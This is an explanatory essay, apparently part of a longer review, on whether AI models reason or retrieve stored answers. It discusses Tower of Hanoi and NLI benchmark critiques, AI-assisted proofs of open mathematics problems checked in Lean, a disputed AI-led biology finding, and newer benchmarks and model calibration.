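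The second objection was that the full answer could exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for the full solution with 12 disks but not with 13. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. But there were only a few trials, and writing the program may require only recall, since it appears in many textbooks.

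Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first held up. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. These large puzzles are easier than their size suggests because they used a four-person boat. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is over after 197 crossings. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

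The second objection had less support. When the researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, to keep each answer short, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

Neither side's explanation is needed for the collapse itself. Suppose a solver uses the correct method and gets each move right 99% of the time, without noticing its mistakes. Its chance of finishing is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

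| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of an error-free solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move looks like a sudden loss of ability. Asking for a few moves at a time would not help, because every move still has to be right. Giving the model the correct procedure would not help either if the error rate stayed the same, and Shojaee and colleagues found that it did not. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles, and a person would notice and correct many of the errors. The models therefore have a real weakness, but the scores don't show that it comes from copying familiar solutions.

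*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) avoided both flaws that Lawsen had identified. It generates new problems, checks that each has a solution and keeps the answers within a model's output limit. Models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, but their accuracy still collapsed beyond that. On seven-disk puzzles, reasoning models typically made their first fatal error around move 89 of 127, compared with move 23 for other models. Across all 44 kinds of task, GPT-5 scored 66.8% without tools and 83.6% when it could use them, for example to run code. This gain suggests that much of the difficulty lay in carrying out long procedures.

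GPT-4's performance varied widely between versions of the Alice problem. This is stronger evidence of pattern matching than the sharp drop in performance on long puzzles, because the versions were equally long and hard.

#### When accuracy holds up for the wrong reason

A score that stays high after a test is altered can also be misleading. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied tests of language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Some children are playing in the park" contradicts "No children are outside".

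The researchers deleted all the nouns, which makes many of the items difficult or impossible for people. To compare models, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33%, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance accuracy (an R of about 65). Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, a widely used older test, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, which people wrote specifically to fool models.

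Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that the models had memorised MNLI. When they searched a large public collection of training text, they found the first sentences of only 21% of MNLI items, compared with more than 70% in two of ANLI's three parts. The models were also no more likely to keep answering an item correctly after the deletions if its text appeared in the collection.

A shortcut explained the results better. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "no" and "never", which remain after the nouns are deleted. A program can therefore guess the answer from the second sentence alone, and a simple one that did this was right 54% of the time.

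To test this explanation, the researchers built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style and others avoided the best-known clues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested this way. Memorisation can't explain either result, because none of the models could have seen the new items.

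With the words left intact, the models answered 93% to 98% of the clue-free items correctly. They could therefore draw the inference without the usual clues, even though they could also use the clues when they were available. Their use of clues doesn't prove that they fail to understand the sentences, and a model's use of a shortcut on one test is weak evidence that it needs one.

The new items were easier than those in MNLI, two language models wrote the second sentences for most of them, and usually only one volunteer checked each item. They may contain clues nobody has identified. The same eight models scored between 51% and 78% on the original ANLI items, so their high accuracy on the new items doesn't extend to all difficult items.

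### Which results may be out of date

Most of these scores come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Study | Most recent models tested |
|---|---|
| Alice problem | Reasoning models from early 2025 |
| Letter strings | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, after further training |
| *OMEGA* | o4-mini, from April 2025 |
| Apple's puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, at their lowest reasoning settings |
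| Invented documents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Language inference | Grok 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B |

An earlier preprint, *None of the Others* (2025), reported results on the "none of the other answers" test for models such as o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The puzzle results have had the most follow-up, with tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and GPT-5 in 2026. Those tests corrected the mistake about River Crossing and found the same difficulty with long Hanoi solutions, but they too predate the strongest models of late 2026. The chess results are more recent, but they cover Claude and Gemini with little or no reasoning, and reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's play. A rerun of the Alice problem would be especially useful with new wording and many more combinations of numbers, since current models may have been trained on the published versions.

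## What solving new problems shows

A model that solves an altered version of a familiar problem may have learned from the original. If nobody has solved a problem, the training data contain no solution to it. In autumn 2026, AI models settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which refutes the claim that they can only return stored answers. It is harder to say whether the proofs contain new ideas, how many attempts failed and how much people guided the work.

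### How a computer checks a proof

Open problems in mathematics are also good tests because a computer can check a proof, usually with a program called Lean. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Many Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean.

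A Lean proof is a stricter test than an exam that marks only final answers. Guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and some of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained reached correct answers through incorrect steps. Lean rejects a proof if any step is incorrect, so a model is very unlikely to get a proof with thousands of steps right by luck.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, since a small change to a definition can make a theorem trivial. They also can't assume that a written proof follows the same argument as the Lean version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not match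 the written one. The theorem can be true even if the written argument for it is faulty.

### Three results from November 2026

#### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. Researchers call the lowest achievable power ω. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to fill in. By 2024 researchers had methods with a power of about 2.371, and many expected ω to be 2.

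OpenAI's models proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work of the best methods by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method and 4 if ω had been 2. An October paper showed that 9/4 is achievable, and one from 24 November showed that nothing lower is. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument of the second paper:

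1. Suppose some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. It could then repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for such networks.
4. Repeated compression would push the cost below that minimum, so the algorithm can't exist.

Several mathematicians have since found their own proofs that 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean. In early December the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the code for the theorem about networks, and two separate checkers accepted it, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026).

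This result is especially strong evidence that the model was not repeating a stored answer, because a model that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have output 2.

#### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a cube. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never more than n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides, three dimensions and a diameter of three, so it meets this limit exactly. The question matters for optimisation because the simplex method, a standard technique, searches for the best solution by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

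In 2010 Francisco Santos built a polytope with a diameter of 1.05(n − d), which narrowly disproved the conjecture. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers then turned to a weaker version, in which the limit only has to be some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. Experts disagreed about whether this version was likely to be true.

A 57-page paper that OpenAI released on 24 November proves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture false, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many on questions he had posed or studied.

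#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) gives an accessible version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a title mocking a well-known phrase for language models. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(x), we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number differs from this by no more than roughly √n, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √n is 1,000.

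On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib.
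- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports his own checks, one of which went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors. Even a tiny rate of unnoticed errors would ruin a proof this long, as it would a long Tower of Hanoi solution, but the proof checker Lean changes the task by rejecting faulty steps so that the model can try again. The model worked with this checker and a mathematician, so the result doesn't show that it could write such a proof unaided.

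### New ideas or new combinations?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the models recombined what they had read. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof.

Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a mixture of existing and new ideas. The argument is based on one by the mathematician Stepanov, which settled a similar question in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times that a solution repeats, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. New ideas from a simplified version of the problem led Alpöge and Claude to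 imitate multiplicity with a chain of known operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) reports that, on a first look, the proof draws on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. Many of the ingredients are therefore old, but at least one way of combining them seems to be new. The same would be true of most human proofs. If "recombination" includes a combination that experts had missed for more than 160 years, then saying that models only recombine ideas no longer identifies a limit on what they can do.

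A more useful question would be whether experts who knew the ingredients would have found the decisive steps obvious. They can't judge that until they understand the proof. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The method for multiplying matrices is easier to assess. Mathematicians re-proved it within weeks, and some also showed that this kind of argument can't give anything better than 9/4.

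The proofs are also evidence about whether models reason. A model that works on a proof until Lean accepts it is searching for intermediate steps, which counts as reasoning in Nwadike and colleagues' sense. Each step may still come from learned associations, as Studdiford and Lupyan would expect, so the results rule out retrieval as an explanation but not every form of pattern matching.

### Failed attempts and human help

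In October OpenAI released 377 results from one of its internal models and said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If so, a person chose the problem but did little to steer the search. For the Hirsch result, though, OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, the computing time or the amount of human steering (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

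The Riemann proof took a lot of human guidance. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. Marcus concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That is fair in this case, but it doesn't explain the results that came from a single prompt.

Failures are harder to count because companies mostly announce successes. A mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions in August, a success rate of 2%. Anthropic did report one failure that month, when Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound.

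How much the failures matter depends on what someone wants to know. Unlike a correct answer on a multiple-choice test, a valid proof of an open problem is practically impossible to produce by luck, so even one success in 500 attempts shows that a model can go beyond stored answers. But someone who wants to know whether a model will solve *their* problem needs the success rate, and 2% would be low. Companies could also have chosen famous problems that happened to suit AI. The Riemann hypothesis is good evidence against that, because people had named it in advance as a landmark.

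### How to tell whether a finding is new

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is new. Outside mathematics, even confirming that a result is true is difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

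Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. CNN covered the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

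The dispute mixes up two kinds of novelty. Scientific credit depends on whether anyone had found the system before, but a test of the model depends only on whether the model, or the people directing it, already had the answer. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents found the system independently, and the Copenhagen team's earlier work doesn't weaken the evidence of the agents' ability. If hints from people narrowed the search, the evidence is weaker even if the finding is new to science. Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without complete records of the prompts and the search. Searching published papers wouldn't settle it either, because the earlier work was unpublished.

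### Tests built from new tasks

Open problems are too few and too uneven to give a score, so researchers also write new tasks with known answers. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as "keep only the largest shape and paint it red", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, remembering earlier answers should help little.

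Scores on these puzzles depend heavily on how much computing power a model uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The organisers released a harder second version in 2025, keeping only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The third version replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves.

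FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of difficult mathematics problems written for the test. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Such a large improvement is hard to attribute to memory, though leaks are harder to rule out for a test with known answers than for an open problem.

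For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch then gave six recent models tasks closer to ordinary work, drawn from its own research, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

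These results are compatible with the proofs. Internal models produced the proofs, while Epoch's headline comparison is between publicly available models. The difference between the tasks could matter more. Lean rejects a bad first attempt, so the model has to try again, but no such check exists for a dull research question or a badly chosen headline result. Models could tend to settle for their first attempt in both kinds of task, and this would only do damage where nothing forces them to try again.

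### Does this extend to beliefs and self-knowledge?

Success in mathematics is some evidence about belief problems, because both can require a long search through steps that depend on one another. Thinking mode, which helps with mathematics, also improved many models' results in Ackerman's game of asking, telling and passing. But models have often failed belief tests by misjudging something the text didn't state, such as whether Adu can see the flower on the suitcase, or whether anything happened while the player was out of the room. In a Lean proof every assumption is stated, so a model could be excellent at deriving what follows from stated assumptions and still miss one that any onlooker would make. High mathematics scores have also been a poor guide to performance on much simpler problems that require a change of viewpoint, such as the question about Alice's friends.

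Marcus doubts that the methods behind the Riemann proof will carry over to fields without formal checking, such as biology, business and robotics. Belief stories and self-forecasts are easier cases because a computer can score the answers. Sclar and colleagues' program works out what each character believes, and a forecast of success can be checked against the result. Developers could therefore train models on both, but a high score would then raise the old question of whether the training had taught the ability or only how to pass the test.

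Being able to solve a problem is also different from knowing that one can. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". People shared this forecast because it was so wrong, so it is weak evidence of Claude's calibration in general. Still, Claude was underconfident here, while models were overconfident on coding tasks. Human forecasters had also not expected a proof until around 2035, so Claude may have been repeating how hard people thought the problem was instead of judging its own ability. In Epoch's test, the models overrated their own output, preferring it to better human work.

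A company with hundreds of open problems to try could test problem-solving and self-prediction together. It would ask the model for a probability of success before each attempt, then publish every forecast and outcome, including failures. This record would provide the missing success rate and show whether a model that can prove new theorems can also predict which ones it can prove.
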